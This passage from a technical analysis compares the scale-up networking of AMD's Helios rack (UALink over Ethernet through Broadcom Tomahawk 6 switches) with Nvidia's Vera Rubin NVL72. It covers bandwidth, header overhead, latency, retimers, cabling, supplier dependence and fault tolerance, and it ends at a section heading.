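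Analysts who compared the racks before Nvidia's cut agreed that their raw bandwidth was similar. In July, Burke (2026) found in *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* that the roughly 260 TB per second in Helios matched NVLink 6. Chen and colleagues and Tom's Hardware had already concluded that the two racks were similar.

Burke is an analyst at Futurum, a research and advisory firm that discloses past or present work with many technology companies, including those in the article. This matters little for the bandwidth finding, because the lane counts lead to the same answer. But all three assessments compare specifications, so they do not amount to three separate tests. Burke noted that neither rack had public third-party benchmarks from production use. Fierce Network's *AMD's Helios bets AI networking on open Ethernet* (2026) reported that AMD's key networking performance figures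 came from simulations.

Burke also repeated AMD's claim of 50 per cent more scale-out bandwidth than Nvidia, at 43 TB per second per rack. The figure covers the network between racks and assumes three network cards per GPU. Shan and colleagues expect most customers to buy two, which would reduce the total to 28.8 TB per second. That equals Nvidia's original figure and is below the 32.4 TB per second Nvidia lists now.

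### Figures that are easy to misread

Comparing the MI455X's one-way bandwidth of 1.8 TB per second with a Rubin GPU's two-way bandwidth of 3 TB per second makes Nvidia's links look much faster than AMD's. The mistake is harder to spot because Nvidia's table has a note marking scale-out bandwidth as bidirectional but no such note for NVLink.

An NVLink 6 rack has 36 switch chips, arranged in nine trays of four. Each chip handles 28.8 *terabits* (3.6 TB) per second in one direction, or 7.2 TB per second in both directions combined. A tray therefore handles 28.8 *terabytes* per second in both directions. The one-way chip figure and the two-way tray figure have the same digits because four chips times two directions happens to equal the eight bits in a byte. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that each rack had nine switches with 28 TB per second of bandwidth each, which is nearly right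 for a tray but about four times too high for a single chip.

Shan and colleagues give 256 GB per second as the bandwidth between an MI455X and one of its network cards, over eight lanes of 128-gigabit UALink. That is 128 GB per second each way, enough for a card that sends 100 GB per second. This connection is separate from the scale-up link between GPUs, which has 14 times the bandwidth.

The network-card connection also explains how a Helios rack can contain UALink without Ethernet yet lack a native-UALink scale-up network. ServeTheHome reports that the MI455X relies on UALink in two ways, one of which is UALoE for the links between GPUs. AMD says the network card connects to the host by PCI Express, which is compatible with Shan and colleagues' account if "host" means the CPU.

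### What peak bandwidth leaves out

The rack reaches its advertised bandwidth only if every GPU sends and receives at full speed at once. Traffic is often less even. If many tokens need the same expert in a mixture-of-experts model, many GPUs send data to one. When 71 GPUs all send to a single MI455X, they share the 1.8 TB per second that it can receive, or about 25 GB per second each, and the rack delivers 1.4 per cent of its theoretical maximum. Nvidia's rack has the same bottleneck.

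Peak figures also include the headers that accompany the data, and they assume that every switch chip is working.

Bandwidth matters less as transfers get smaller. At full speed, an 18-kilobyte message takes 10 nanoseconds to send on Helios and 12 on Nvidia's rack with its current specification. If Helios's latency is more than two nanoseconds higher than that of Nvidia's rack, Nvidia's rack delivers the message sooner.

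## What Ethernet adds to each transfer

Tom's Hardware objected that Ethernet in Helios brings higher latency, more protocol overhead and less predictable timing, but gave no measurements. Published specifications and chip data allow a rough check. In large transfers, Ethernet headers probably use about 3 per cent more bandwidth than those of native UALink. An Ethernet switch may add 25 to 125 nanoseconds (ns) each way, according to estimates that do not cover the Tomahawk 6 specifically. Much of the variation in timing has causes that also affect native UALink and NVLink.

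### One write through UALoE

Suppose a program on one GPU writes 256 bytes, a typical unit for GPU memory, into another GPU's memory. AMD has only outlined the stages of this transfer, so the details here come from the closest public model, Broadcom's *Scale Up Ethernet Framework* (SUE, 2025). It specifies how accelerators send memory operations to each other through Ethernet switches. UALoE has the same purpose but may differ from SUE in any of these details.

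1. The program stores the data at an address that belongs to the other GPU. For bulk transfers, it can hand the work to a direct memory access (DMA) engine, a circuit that copies data while the GPU's processors do something else. AMD splits this engine in two. A front end divides the job into pieces, and back ends beside the network links send them.
2. A UALoE interface packs the write into an Ethernet frame, alone or with other writes, and can encrypt it. In SUE, each write carries an 18-byte command with details such as its address and length. The frame carries a sequence number, checksums and the identity of the receiving GPU.
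3. The link hardware adds an error-correcting code, which consists of extra bits that let the receiver repair a limited amount of damage.
4. The frame crosses a copper cable to one of the 12 Tomahawk 6 chips. The switch chip repairs any errors, reads the destination and sends the frame on towards the receiving GPU with fresh error-correction bits.
5. The receiving GPU checks the frame, unpacks it and writes the 256 bytes to its memory.
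6. The receiver acknowledges the frame. In SUE, the acknowledgement is a sequence number in the header of a frame going the other way. If the receiver reports a missing frame, the sender repeats that frame and every later one.

According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive*, the GPU's own input/output dies provide the complete UALoE connection, so the write never passes through a separate network card. AMD says the interfaces' control logic and buffers are much more compact than a full Ethernet card's because they handle only memory operations between GPUs over short links.

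A UALoE write doesn't need software to set up each connection, which removes one common source of delay in Ethernet networking. Transfers that do need this step take tens of microseconds, according to Sharada Yeluri's analysis of scale-up networks, published by APNIC (2025), the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region. Delays measured on ordinary Ethernet clusters are therefore a poor guide to Helios.

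AMD gave more details at the 2026 Hot Chips conference. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios MI400 System Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), each GPU has 18 UALoE adapters, each running at 800 gigabits per second, and uses a "lightweight, reliable protocol". The adapters can resend lost data over a single link or from end to end. AMD has not published the frame format, the header size, the error-correcting code or the delay of any stage.

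### The same write through native UALink

Native UALink sends the same kind of request in fixed-size units called flits. Kalyanasundharam (2025), an AMD engineer who co-chairs the UALink consortium's technical task force, describes the stages in *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification*.

The 256 bytes of data fill four 64-byte flits, and an 8-byte request header takes up part of another. The link hardware packs these small flits into a larger one of 640 bytes, which includes its own header and a checksum. Error correction then expands the 640 bytes to 680, so a UALink lane must signal at 212.5 gigabits per second to deliver 200.

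UALink takes its electrical signalling and most of its error correction from Ethernet. Native UALink and UALink over Ethernet therefore send similar signals over similar cables, so the overhead Ethernet adds must come mainly from how it packages data and how its switches are designed.

Each 640-byte flit fits exactly into one block of the error-correcting code, so a block that the code cannot repair damages only one flit. Ethernet frames vary in length and may not line up with the blocks, so one bad block can damage parts of two frames.

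UALink repairs such losses with link-level retry. The device at the receiving end of each cable checks every flit and requests a new copy of any damaged one from the device at the other end. The sending GPU does not have to wait for the receiving GPU to detect the loss.

Credit-based flow control prevents another kind of loss, which occurs when data arrives faster than a device can store it. The receiver grants the sender credits for the free space in its buffer. Each transmission uses some of these credits, and the sender stops when it has none left. When the write reaches the other GPU, that GPU returns a 4-byte response.

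If link-level retry fails, a UALoE adapter can still send the data again, which native UALink cannot do. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a survey of eleven scale-up networks, found that UALink detects errors end to end but does not retransmit end to end.

### How much of the link the headers take

The share of a link that carries useful data is:

efficiency = payload ÷ (payload + headers)

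APNIC counts 42 bytes of fixed overhead in each SUE frame that uses Broadcom's compact addressing header. The gap and start marker between frames take 20 bytes, the addressing header 6, the sequence numbers and related fields 8, and two checksums totaling 8. Each write also needs an 18-byte command.

A single 256-byte write therefore takes up 316 bytes on the link, an efficiency of 81 per cent. A 64-byte write takes up 124 bytes, an efficiency of only 52 per cent.

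Packing several writes into one frame spreads the fixed 42 bytes over more data. A SUE frame can hold up to 4,096 bytes of commands and data, enough for 14 writes of 256 bytes.

| Contents of one SUE frame | Payload (bytes) | Total (bytes) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 64-byte write | 64 | 124 | 52% |
| One 256-byte write | 256 | 316 | 81% |
| Two 256-byte writes | 512 | 590 | 87% |
| Five 256-byte writes | 1,280 | 1,412 | 91% |
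| Fourteen 256-byte writes | 3,584 | 3,878 | 92% |

Kalyanasundharam gives an efficiency of 95.2 per cent for native UALink, based on an example with five 256-byte writes. Their data fills 20 small flits of 64 bytes each. Five request headers, five responses to other writes and one flow-control message fill one more, so 20 of the 21 flits carry data. The true figure is slightly lower because the example leaves out the header and checksum of the 640-byte flit.

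For large transfers, SUE's overhead is about three percentage points higher than native UALink's. An MI455X can send 1.8 TB per second, of which 1.66 TB would be left for data with SUE and 1.71 TB with native UALink. If the chip's native UALink lanes run at only 128 gigabits per second, as SemiAnalysis reported, the slower lanes would reduce native UALink's data rate by far more than its smaller headers could increase it.

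The comparison reverses for a lone write. Xu and colleagues calculate that 256 bytes alone in a 640-byte UALink flit use only 40 per cent of it. But the wasted space hardly matters, because other requests fill it on a busy link, and a GPU sends a nearly empty flit only when it has little else to send.

Native UALink has a clearer advantage when a GPU sends small writes to many others, because it can pack requests for different GPUs into the same flit. Each SUE frame goes to a single GPU, so five 256-byte writes to five GPUs need five frames, at 81 per cent efficiency. Native UALink could stay near 95 per cent if it can compress the five addresses as well as in Kalyanasundharam's example. Tom's Hardware's objection to overhead is therefore strongest for small writes to many GPUs.

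Packing several writes into one frame can also slow a transfer. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, represents each token with 14,336 bytes, or 56 writes of 256 bytes. Four full SUE frames could carry them at 92 per cent efficiency, but each frame would occupy a 400-gigabit link for 78 ns. An MI455X could instead spread the writes over all 36 of its links, with only one or two in each frame. Efficiency would drop to between 81 and 87 per cent, but the GPU would finish sending in 12 ns.

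According to ServeTheHome, UALoE adjusts its packing to trade bandwidth against latency. AMD has not published the rules for this adjustment. It makes sense to pack tightly when the links are busy and to send writes immediately when the links are idle, because header overhead limits speed only on a full link.

AMD has given one figure that looks like achieved bandwidth. ServeTheHome's *AMD MI400 GPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports 3.2 TB per second for the MI455X's scale-up network, 89 per cent of its peak of 3.6 TB per second. AMD said this was 3.5 times the MI355X's figure, which implies 0.91 TB per second for the older chip. That is also below the older chip's peak of 1.07, so both figures were probably measured on running hardware. Overhead like SUE's would limit an MI455X to 3.33 TB per second, which could explain two-thirds of the gap between 3.2 and 3.6. The article doesn't give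 the transfer size or the number of GPUs.

Xu and colleagues found too little public information about Nvidia's packet format to calculate the efficiency of NVLink 6, so it is unclear whether Nvidia's headers use a larger or smaller share of the link's bandwidth than AMD's.

### A latency budget

APNIC's analysis also divides a transfer between two accelerators into stages and estimates the delay of each. It covers native UALink and two kinds of Ethernet switch, one designed only for scale-up networks and one designed for scale-out networks too.

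| Delay in nanoseconds | Native UALink | Ethernet, scale-up switch | Ethernet, dual-purpose switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending GPU packs the data | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Link hardware, GPU to switch | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Five metres of copper cable | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Switch | 75 | 100 | 200 |
| Link hardware, switch to GPU | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Five metres of copper cable | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Receiving GPU unpacks the data | 25 | 25 | 25 |
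| Total one way | 471 | 496 | 596 |
| Total round trip | 942 | 992 | 1,192 |

Nearly two-thirds of the UALink delay comes from the link hardware, which both schemes need. Ethernet adds 5 per cent to the round trip with the specialised switch and 27 per cent with the dual-purpose one. None of the columns includes retimers, which add further delay.

Yeluri had no obvious reason to favour Ethernet and later argued for UALink at a conference covered by Converge Digest. But these are rough estimates from 2025, before anyone could test a finished UALink switch. Real delays depend heavily on how each supplier builds its chip, according to the analysis.

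The Tomahawk 6 probably belongs in the dual-purpose column, because AMD describes the switches in Helios as standard Ethernet chips. In *Ethernet fabrics for AI Networking*, a talk from Broadcom's switch group, Vaidya (2026) reported a latency below 250 ns on every port for another Broadcom chip, the Tomahawk Ultra, and called that chip proof that Ethernet can meet scale-up needs.

That is a port-to-port figure, so it includes the switch's share of the link hardware. If the switch accounts for half of each 150 ns entry in the table, the corresponding totals are 225 ns for native UALink, 250 ns for the scale-up Ethernet switch and 350 ns for the dual-purpose one. The Tomahawk Ultra therefore roughly matches the estimate for the scale-up Ethernet switch.

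Broadcom's evidence that Ethernet switches can be fast comes from the Tomahawk Ultra, but Helios uses 12 Tomahawk 6 chips, which could be slower. The Tomahawk Ultra has a capacity of 51.2 terabits per second, half that of the Tomahawk 6, so AMD would have needed at least 21 of them.

Published figures for complete networks are mostly design targets. Empty cells mark figures that the companies have not published.

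| | Switch, port to port | GPU to GPU and back |
|---|---|---|
| UALoE with Tomahawk 6 (Helios) | | |
| Tomahawk Ultra | under 250 ns | |
| SUE (design requirement) | | under 2,000 ns |
| Native UALink (target) | | under 1,000 ns |
| NVLink 6 | | |

UALink's target assumes cables shorter than four metres, while SUE allows up to ten metres between an accelerator and a switch, so the difference between the two targets does not mean that Ethernet is twice as slow. For five-metre cables, SUE's budget is about 500 ns each way, which is ambitious according to APNIC's analysis.

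Error correction could widen the gap beyond the estimates in the first table, which assume identical link hardware. Ethernet often interleaves four blocks of error-correcting code to spread a burst of errors across them. The receiver must collect all four before it can finish decoding. On a 400-gigabit link, one block takes 12.8 ns to arrive and four take 51.2 ns. UALink allows one-way or two-way interleaving, which is faster but repairs fewer bursts. Compared with four-way interleaving, one-way would cut the delay by up to 77 ns over the two links between a pair of GPUs.

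Ethernet can also reduce this delay. Broadcom recommends a shorter error-correcting code for scale-up networks and used one when it measured the Tomahawk Ultra. If Helios also uses a fast code, most of the 77 ns difference would disappear.

Longer delays do not necessarily slow large transfers, because a GPU can send new data before earlier writes have been acknowledged. To keep its links full at 1.8 TB per second, it needs about 1.7 MB in flight if the round trip takes 942 ns and 2.1 MB if it takes 1,192 ns. The extra delay matters more when each step has to wait for the previous one. Xu and colleagues estimate that fast text generation leaves 4 to 10 microseconds for each collective, so adding 125 ns to a one-way trip would use 1 to 3 per cent of that time for each such trip in the collective.

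A native UALink switch might save more time by doing some of the GPUs' work. The April 2026 UALink 2.0 specification lets switches carry out an all-reduce, according to Xu and colleagues. This can cut the number of exchanges between GPUs, as Nvidia's switches already do. The feature is optional, and AMD's descriptions of UALoE do not mention an equivalent.

Whether NVLink 6 is faster than UALoE is unknown. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) describes latency in scale-up networks as uniform between every pair of GPUs but gives no value for NVLink 6. Nvidia may well have an advantage because it designs the GPU and switch together, but any estimate of its size would be a guess.

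### Congestion, lost data and late arrivals

A network with one switch between each pair of GPUs avoids much of the congestion that gave Ethernet its reputation for irregular delays. In a large data centre, unrelated transfers can share a cable between two switches. Helios has no such cables in its scale-up network, so traffic for one GPU does not compete with traffic for another on the way out of the switch.

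Broadcom identifies incast, when several GPUs send to the same GPU at once, as the one remaining performance problem in such a network. Suppose 71 GPUs each send 18 kilobytes to the 72nd. At 1.8 TB per second, the combined 1.28 MB takes 710 ns to arrive. Even with a perfect switch, the last message therefore arrives about 700 ns later than it would if sent alone. This delay is much larger than the estimated differences between the switches.

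The switch has to store the waiting data in a buffer. Ordinary Ethernet switches can discard frames when their buffers fill, but loads and stores cannot tolerate missing data. Scale-up networks are therefore lossless, so a sender has to stop before the buffer overflows.

In Ethernet's older method, Priority Flow Control, a switch with a nearly full buffer signals the sender to pause one class of traffic. This can delay data unrelated to the congestion, a problem called head-of-line blocking. If a GPU is sending to a busy neighbour and an idle one over the same link, the pause stops both transfers. Data also keeps arriving until the pause takes effect, and according to APNIC's analysis, the method needs twice as much buffer space as credits do.

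Credits give finer control over the buffer and, according to Xu and colleagues, reduce head-of-line blocking. They do not always eliminate it, because transfers to different GPUs may still share the same credits on a link. SUE can use either method. AMD lists flow control and congestion management among UALoE's features but does not name the methods, so it is hard to tell how Helios would behave during a burst.

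Broadcom's 2025 SUE specification recommends advanced congestion control in the accelerators so that the network rarely has to pause, but Xu and colleagues report that its successor, SUE-T, treats congestion control as unnecessary in a one-switch network. The difference matters mainly for incast, where slowing the senders early could keep other traffic from waiting behind theirs.

Damaged data also causes delays. According to APNIC's analysis, a typical error rate after correction is one wrong bit in 10¹⁵, or one error every 2.8 hours on a 100-gigabit link. A fully loaded Helios rack moves about 2 × 10¹⁵ bits per second between its GPUs and switches, counting both directions, so the same error rate would mean about two errors a second.

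On the estimates above, link-level retry adds about 350 ns per error, the time for one trip over the link to report the damage and another to resend the data. An end-to-end retry takes a microsecond or more. Even if the GPUs ran 100,000 collectives a second, only about two of them would encounter an error. At that error rate, damaged data would hardly affect the rack's timing, although a faulty cable could produce many more errors.

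Differences in frame size add smaller variations in delay. On a 400-gigabit link, an urgent write that arrives just after a full SUE frame starts may wait 78 ns, compared with 13 ns behind a 640-byte UALink flit. Limiting the number of writes in each frame would make the wait shorter and more regular but would require more headers.

The important measure of predictability is tail latency under a realistic load. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* warns that any degradation in the interconnect slows the whole group of GPUs to the speed of its weakest link, but AMD has not published such a figure for UALoE. Vaidya's figure for the Tomahawk Ultra applies to all of that chip's ports, but the talk's slides do not show how busy they were.

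### The reply from AMD and Broadcom

UALoE, native UALink and Nvidia's rack all use a single switch between GPUs. AMD argues that this design minimises latency and improves congestion management. It does so compared with an ordinary data-centre network, where traffic may cross several switches, but it gives UALoE no advantage over native UALink or Nvidia's rack.

Broadcom has a better answer to the objection that Ethernet was never designed for accelerators. Vaidya wrote that "commodity Ethernet" is the wrong baseline because suppliers have changed Ethernet for this purpose. Scale-up Ethernet can have shorter headers, link-level retry and credit-based flow control, so it shares much of what once distinguished native UALink.

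Suppliers made these changes quickly. Broadcom released SUE in April 2025 and contributed it to the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that publishes open designs for data-centre hardware. OCP developed it into SUE-T, whose base specification came out in October 2026. SUE-T covers the accelerators' part of the work, which is to pack memory operations, deliver them and resend any that are lost.

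ESUN (Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking) is a separate OCP effort that covers the frames and the switches. OCP released version 1.0 in March 2026. According to Converge Digest, it replaces the usual internet headers with a 4-byte header and includes link-level retry and both methods of flow control.

Xu and colleagues calculate that a 256-byte write takes 334 bytes in RoCEv2, the common way to send RDMA traffic over Ethernet, and at least 302 bytes in the new format, which uses SUE-T and ESUN. The share of bytes that carry data rises from 77 per cent to at most 85 per cent, excluding the gaps between frames.

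AMD uses its own UALoE in place of SUE-T and can run it over ESUN. TrendForce (2025) reported that AMD joined ESUN in October 2025. In SiliconANGLE's *Co-design networking powers AMD Helios rack-scale AI* (2026), AMD's Soni Jiandani said the company had worked closely with Meta on UALoE. Meta is also one of the companies leading ESUN, so AMD helped shape the standard with a large buyer of this equipment.

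A Helios rack may support ESUN without using all its features. AMD has confirmed link-level retry for UALoE but has not said whether the first racks use the short header or credits. ESUN 1.0 appeared only three months before AMD's partners exhibited those racks, and some of its functions have to be built into the switch chip.

These improvements narrow Ethernet's gap with native UALink more clearly than they help Helios compete with Nvidia. NVLink already uses link-level retry and credit-based flow control, according to Xu and colleagues. Adding them to Ethernet therefore removes two possible disadvantages for Helios, but this is not evidence of which rack delivers a small write sooner.

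## What the built hardware shows: retimers, cables and failures

Most of the connections between GPUs and switches in Helios may need retimers, extra chips that Nvidia's rack does without. In July 2026 Shan and colleagues reported that each rack needs more than 550 retimers, on up to 85 per cent of these connections, because the MI455X's signals weaken too much on the way to the switch. They also reported reliability problems with the copper backplane, the cables at the back of the rack that join the compute trays to the switch trays.

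SemiAnalysis attributes these findings to supply-chain checks and its own engineering analysis, but names no source and gives no measurements from a rack. In the same article, it gives AMD a "great chance of success" if the company can solve its production problems and provide its software teams with enough GPUs, so hostility to AMD is unlikely to explain the findings.

### Why the signals weaken

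Each lane in Helios signals at 212 gigabits per second over copper. At this speed, the current flows mostly near the surface of the wire, where roughness adds resistance, and the insulation turns part of the signal into heat. Chu and colleagues add that abrupt changes in the path, such as a hole that carries the signal between layers of a circuit board, reflect some of the signal backwards.

How much loss a link can tolerate depends on its SerDes, the circuits that turn a chip's data into a fast serial signal and back. Shan and colleagues think AMD's SerDes are the weak point. They suggest that the circuits may perform worse because AMD built them to carry several protocols at different speeds, or may simply be lower quality than Nvidia's.

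The rack's height is a less likely cause. Helios has nine compute trays above its six switch trays and nine below, so its signals travel a shorter distance than those in Nvidia's previous rack, the GB300 NVL72, which has nine switch trays. But Helios is wider than Nvidia's racks, and Chu and colleagues warned that a wider rack can make signals travel further across circuit boards, where they weaken faster than in cables.

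Nvidia's backplane has no retimers. NVLink 6 crosses at least a metre of copper without them, even though it sends data in both directions over the same pair of wires and so tolerates much less signal loss. A 72-GPU copper rack can therefore work at this speed without retimers. This supports the criticism of AMD's circuits, although the two racks also differ in their boards and cables.

### Meta's rack and the 85 per cent

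In their summary, Shan and colleagues give the 85 per cent figure as an upper limit for Helios in general, but in their detailed account they give it as the approximate share for the racks Meta is buying, which differ from the standard design.

Most of Meta's orders are for a reduced MI455X, with four compute dies instead of the standard eight and six memory stacks instead of 12. Each stack has eight layers of memory chips instead of 12. If each layer holds as much as in the standard chip, Meta's version has 144 GB of memory, a third of the standard 432 GB. Meta's infrastructure teams chose it for recommendation systems, which select the posts and advertisements that users see. According to Shan and colleagues, TBD Lab, another group within Meta, has no interest in it because it has too little computing power and memory compared with Rubin.

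Meta's rack has six Ethernet switches of 51.2 terabits per second each, for a total of 307 terabits per second, compared with 1,229 in the standard rack. Meta also moves the power supplies to a separate rack.

The retimer count fits the standard rack much better than Meta's version. A standard rack has 5,184 lanes between its GPUs and switch chips. If 85 per cent of them need retimers and each retimer serves eight lanes, the rack needs 551 retimers. Meta's switches support only 1,536 lanes at 200 gigabits per second, and 85 per cent of those would need about 163.

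The count and the percentage match so closely that Shan and colleagues probably calculated one from the other, so they do not confirm each other. The safest reading is that the figure of about 85 per cent applies to Meta's racks and is the upper limit for the standard rack. If only half the lanes in a standard rack needed retimers, it would still have 324, a large number of chips that Nvidia does not have to buy.

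### What retimers add

A retimer recovers the bits the sender transmitted and sends a clean copy with fresh timing, whereas a simple amplifier would strengthen the noise along with the signal. In Helios the retimers sit in the switch trays, so a GPU's signal crosses the whole backplane before it reaches one.

A transfer between two GPUs passes through up to two retimers, one on the way into the switch and one on the way out. Shan and colleagues do not estimate the delay, which depends heavily on whether the retimers correct errors. A retimer that corrects errors must wait for either one block of error-correcting code, which takes 12.8 nanoseconds on a 400-gigabit link, or four interleaved blocks, which take 51.2 nanoseconds. Two such retimers would add at least 26 or 102 nanoseconds each way. Retimers that only copy the bits avoid this wait.

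At the high end, retimers would delay a transfer about as much as the Ethernet switch, which adds 25 to 125 nanoseconds each way by APNIC's estimates. Leaving 15 per cent of the lanes without retimers would not help much, because a large transfer uses lanes to all 12 switch chips and finishes only when its slowest part arrives.

Shan and colleagues say that retimers add to the rack's cost and power use but give no figures for either. If each of the 551 retimers used 10 watts, an illustrative figure, together they would use 5.5 kilowatts, about 2.5 to 3 per cent of the 180 to 220 kilowatts that Chu and colleagues give for Vera Rubin NVL72. Each $100 in a retimer's price would add $55,100 to the cost of the rack.

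Retimers also make each rack slower to set up, because engineers have to tune them to their cables. Shan and colleagues expect this to be very tedious.

### Cables and production trouble

Helios has 10,368 pairs of copper wires in its backplane, twice as many as Nvidia's rack. Shan and colleagues estimate that the cabling costs $68,928 per rack, of which $44,352 is for the backplane and $24,576 for flyover cables, which carry signals above a circuit board inside a tray. The estimate excludes the retimers, which would cost almost as much as all the cabling if they cost $125 each.

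According to Chu and colleagues, the 5,000-cable backplane in Nvidia's Blackwell racks, the generation before Vera Rubin, caused significant reliability problems, and doubling the number of cables would have made failures more likely. Nvidia avoided the extra cables by sending signals in both directions over each pair of wires. But this means a link can fail if the circuits that separate the two signals are slightly out of sync.

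Even when defects are rare, a rack with more wires is more likely to contain a faulty one. If one pair in 10,000 were faulty after assembly, a rack with 5,184 pairs would have a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one faulty pair, and a rack with 10,368 would have a 65 per cent chance. Shan and colleagues do not give the actual defect rate in Helios, or say whether the reported trouble comes from the wires, the connectors or the assembly process.

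The flyover cables add places where a connection can fail. In each switch tray, 1,728 wire pairs run from the backplane connectors to the two Tomahawk chips. Each compute tray has up to 12 more cables between its GPUs and network cards, packed into a space about 4.4 centimetres high alongside cooling tubes and power cables.

Nvidia used similar cables in its Blackwell compute trays, where workers easily damaged them during assembly. In the Vera Rubin compute tray, it replaced the cables with connections through circuit boards. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the change cut the time to assemble a tray from two hours to five minutes. The new design needs more expensive boards, including one with 32 layers for the NVLink switches. Shan and colleagues write that by the time Nvidia announced the design, AMD could no longer adopt the same approach for Helios.

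According to AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure*, the rack's built-in connections let technicians replace a tray without recabling. This is compatible with the criticism of flyover cables. Those cables are inside the tray and complicate building and repairing it, but a finished tray plugs straight into the backplane.

### AMD's response and later reports

Since July, AMD has discussed Helios's progress but has not addressed the retimers. On a call with analysts on 3 November, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that customers including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had "brought their first Helios racks online quickly" and were running their latest models on them (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*).

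If the first racks started quickly, the retimers and backplane did not prevent AMD from building working systems. But Su did not say how many racks were running or how much work each had needed. Engineers also give first deliveries to important customers more attention than they will give later racks, and SemiAnalysis's criticism was mainly about volume production.

The next day, a Korean report, *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* (박, 2026), described Meta's progress more modestly, citing Reuters as saying that Meta was testing early systems. Both descriptions can be true, since a test can include running a customer's newest models on the rack.

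### Which of these costs come from Ethernet

Ethernet accounts for very little of the extra hardware in Helios. The table compares the rack with a native-UALink version that has the same GPUs, each with 72 lanes.

| Cost | Main cause | With native UALink |
|---|---|---|
| Retimers | Loss in the copper and AMD's SerDes | Similar at 200 gigabits per lane, probably fewer at 128 |
| 10,368 wire pairs | Separate pairs for sending and receiving | Same |
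| Flyover cables in switch trays | Tray design | Same unless AMD redesigned the trays |
| Cables from GPUs to network cards | Tray design | Same |
| Reliance on Broadcom's switch chip | Shortage of large switch chips | Reliance on a different supplier |

Native UALink takes its electrical signalling from Ethernet, so at 200 gigabits per second per lane its signals would weaken about as much as Ethernet's in the same copper. If the MI455X's UALink lanes run at only 128 gigabits per second, as SemiAnalysis reports, they might need few or no retimers because of the lower speed. AMD could get much the same effect by slowing down its Ethernet lanes.

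Ethernet may have contributed indirectly to the need for retimers. If AMD weakened the SerDes by making them carry several protocols, the retimers are partly a result of its uncertainty about which switches would be available. A chip built only for Ethernet might have needed fewer of them.

The comparison with Nvidia is less favourable to AMD. Regardless of why Helios has the retimers and additional wires, its buyers pay for them, and Nvidia's rack doesn't have them.

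### Reliance on Broadcom

The first Helios racks depend on Broadcom for both the switch chips and the retimers, although AMD presents its use of Ethernet as a way to give customers a choice of suppliers. When Shan and colleagues examined the rack in July, no other independent company was shipping a suitable switch chip. ServeTheHome describes Helios as AMD and Broadcom hardware combined.

Customers can choose who builds the switch around the chip. EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking* reported in December 2026 that HPE was promoting its version of the rack as offering more choice of supplier. But HPE designed its Juniper switch with Broadcom, so a shortage of Tomahawk 6 chips could delay HPE's racks as well as other manufacturers'.

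This dependence also makes faults harder to resolve. When a link between an MI455X and a Tomahawk 6 fails, the cause may be AMD's GPU, Broadcom's retimer, Broadcom's switch or another company's cable. Shan and colleagues expect such problems to take a good deal of back-and-forth between the companies to solve. Nvidia designs both ends of an NVLink connection and can investigate them together.

Native UALink would have given AMD a different switch supplier but not much more choice, because so few companies are still developing switches for it. Ethernet is more likely to widen the choice now that Marvell has moved to UALoE. A new chip would still have to work with AMD's protocol, and manufacturers would need to test it in a rack they designed around the Tomahawk. Buyers of the first racks might get a choice of switch chip, but only in later purchases.

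### Keeping a job running after a failure

A rack has thousands of cables and hundreds of retimers, so some parts will fail while it is in use. AMD says the network can route around failures without stopping the job or waiting for an operator. Each GPU has 18 separate UALoE connections, which AMD calls stations, spread across the six switch trays. If one path fails, the GPU uses the others, and all 72 GPUs can still reach one another.

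The remaining bandwidth is easy to calculate because, in both racks, each GPU's lanes are divided equally among all the switch chips. The table uses Nvidia's current specification and assumes that both networks can spread traffic evenly over the switches that still work.

| Per GPU, one direction | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| All switches working | 1.80 TB/s | 1.50 TB/s |
| One switch chip lost | 1.65 TB/s (11/12) | 1.46 TB/s (35/36) |
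| One switch tray lost | 1.50 TB/s (5/6) | 1.33 TB/s (8/9) |

A Helios rack that has lost an entire switch tray still has the same peak bandwidth as an undamaged Nvidia rack. Nvidia's rack has three times as many switch chips, so if every chip were equally likely to fail, it would have three times as many failures, but each would remove a third as large a share of the rack's bandwidth.

Smaller faults can be almost as harmful as losing a switch chip. An eight-lane retimer could carry all six lanes between one GPU and one switch chip. If it failed, that GPU's bandwidth would drop to 1.65 TB per second, while the other 71 GPUs kept their full bandwidth. Collectives such as all-reduce would have to wait for the slower GPU, so they would slow down across the rack as if the switch chip had failed. The all-reduce that takes at least 0.79 milliseconds on a healthy rack would take at least 0.86 milliseconds.

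UALoE may recover from a switch failure better than native UALink would. When a switch fails, the data inside it is lost, and link-level retry cannot recover data the switch had already confirmed receiving. A UALoE adapter can still resend that data from the original GPU, whereas with native UALink the software might have to repeat the work or restart the job.

AMD has two programs to manage all this. AMD Fabric OS runs on the switches and detects and responds to faults. AMD Fabric Manager sets up the network and shows operators the condition of the whole rack. AMD has described what the system should do, but has not published how often links fail, how long rerouting takes or how much a running job slows down in the meantime. Operators will need results from racks in service to judge how well the system works.

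Alternative routes cannot replace a failed GPU. Losing one removes 432 GB of memory and whatever part of the model it held, and losing a compute tray removes four times as much. To limit the damage, AMD lets operators divide the rack into virtual pods (vPods), smaller groups of GPUs that run separate jobs. Fierce Network describes them as isolated failure zones. An operator could run a training job on 36 GPUs and serve users from the other 36, and a GPU failure in one half would not stop work in the other.

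This protection limits model size, because a model in a 36-GPU vPod has only 15.6 TB of memory available, half the rack's total. vPods also protect less against switch failures than against GPU failures. Every GPU connects to all 12 switch chips, so unless AMD reserves particular switches for each vPod, losing one chip would cut every job's bandwidth by a twelfth.

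## Performance estimates and benchmark results

The delay and overhead that Ethernet may add in Helios would slow most AI work by about 1 per cent or less, according to a simple estimate. Published benchmarks neither confirm nor refute this, because they measure whole systems that also differ in memory, processors and software. Software probably affects performance much more than the network does. In July 2026, the main open-source programs for running AI models could not yet spread a model's experts across a whole Helios rack.

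### Estimating communication time

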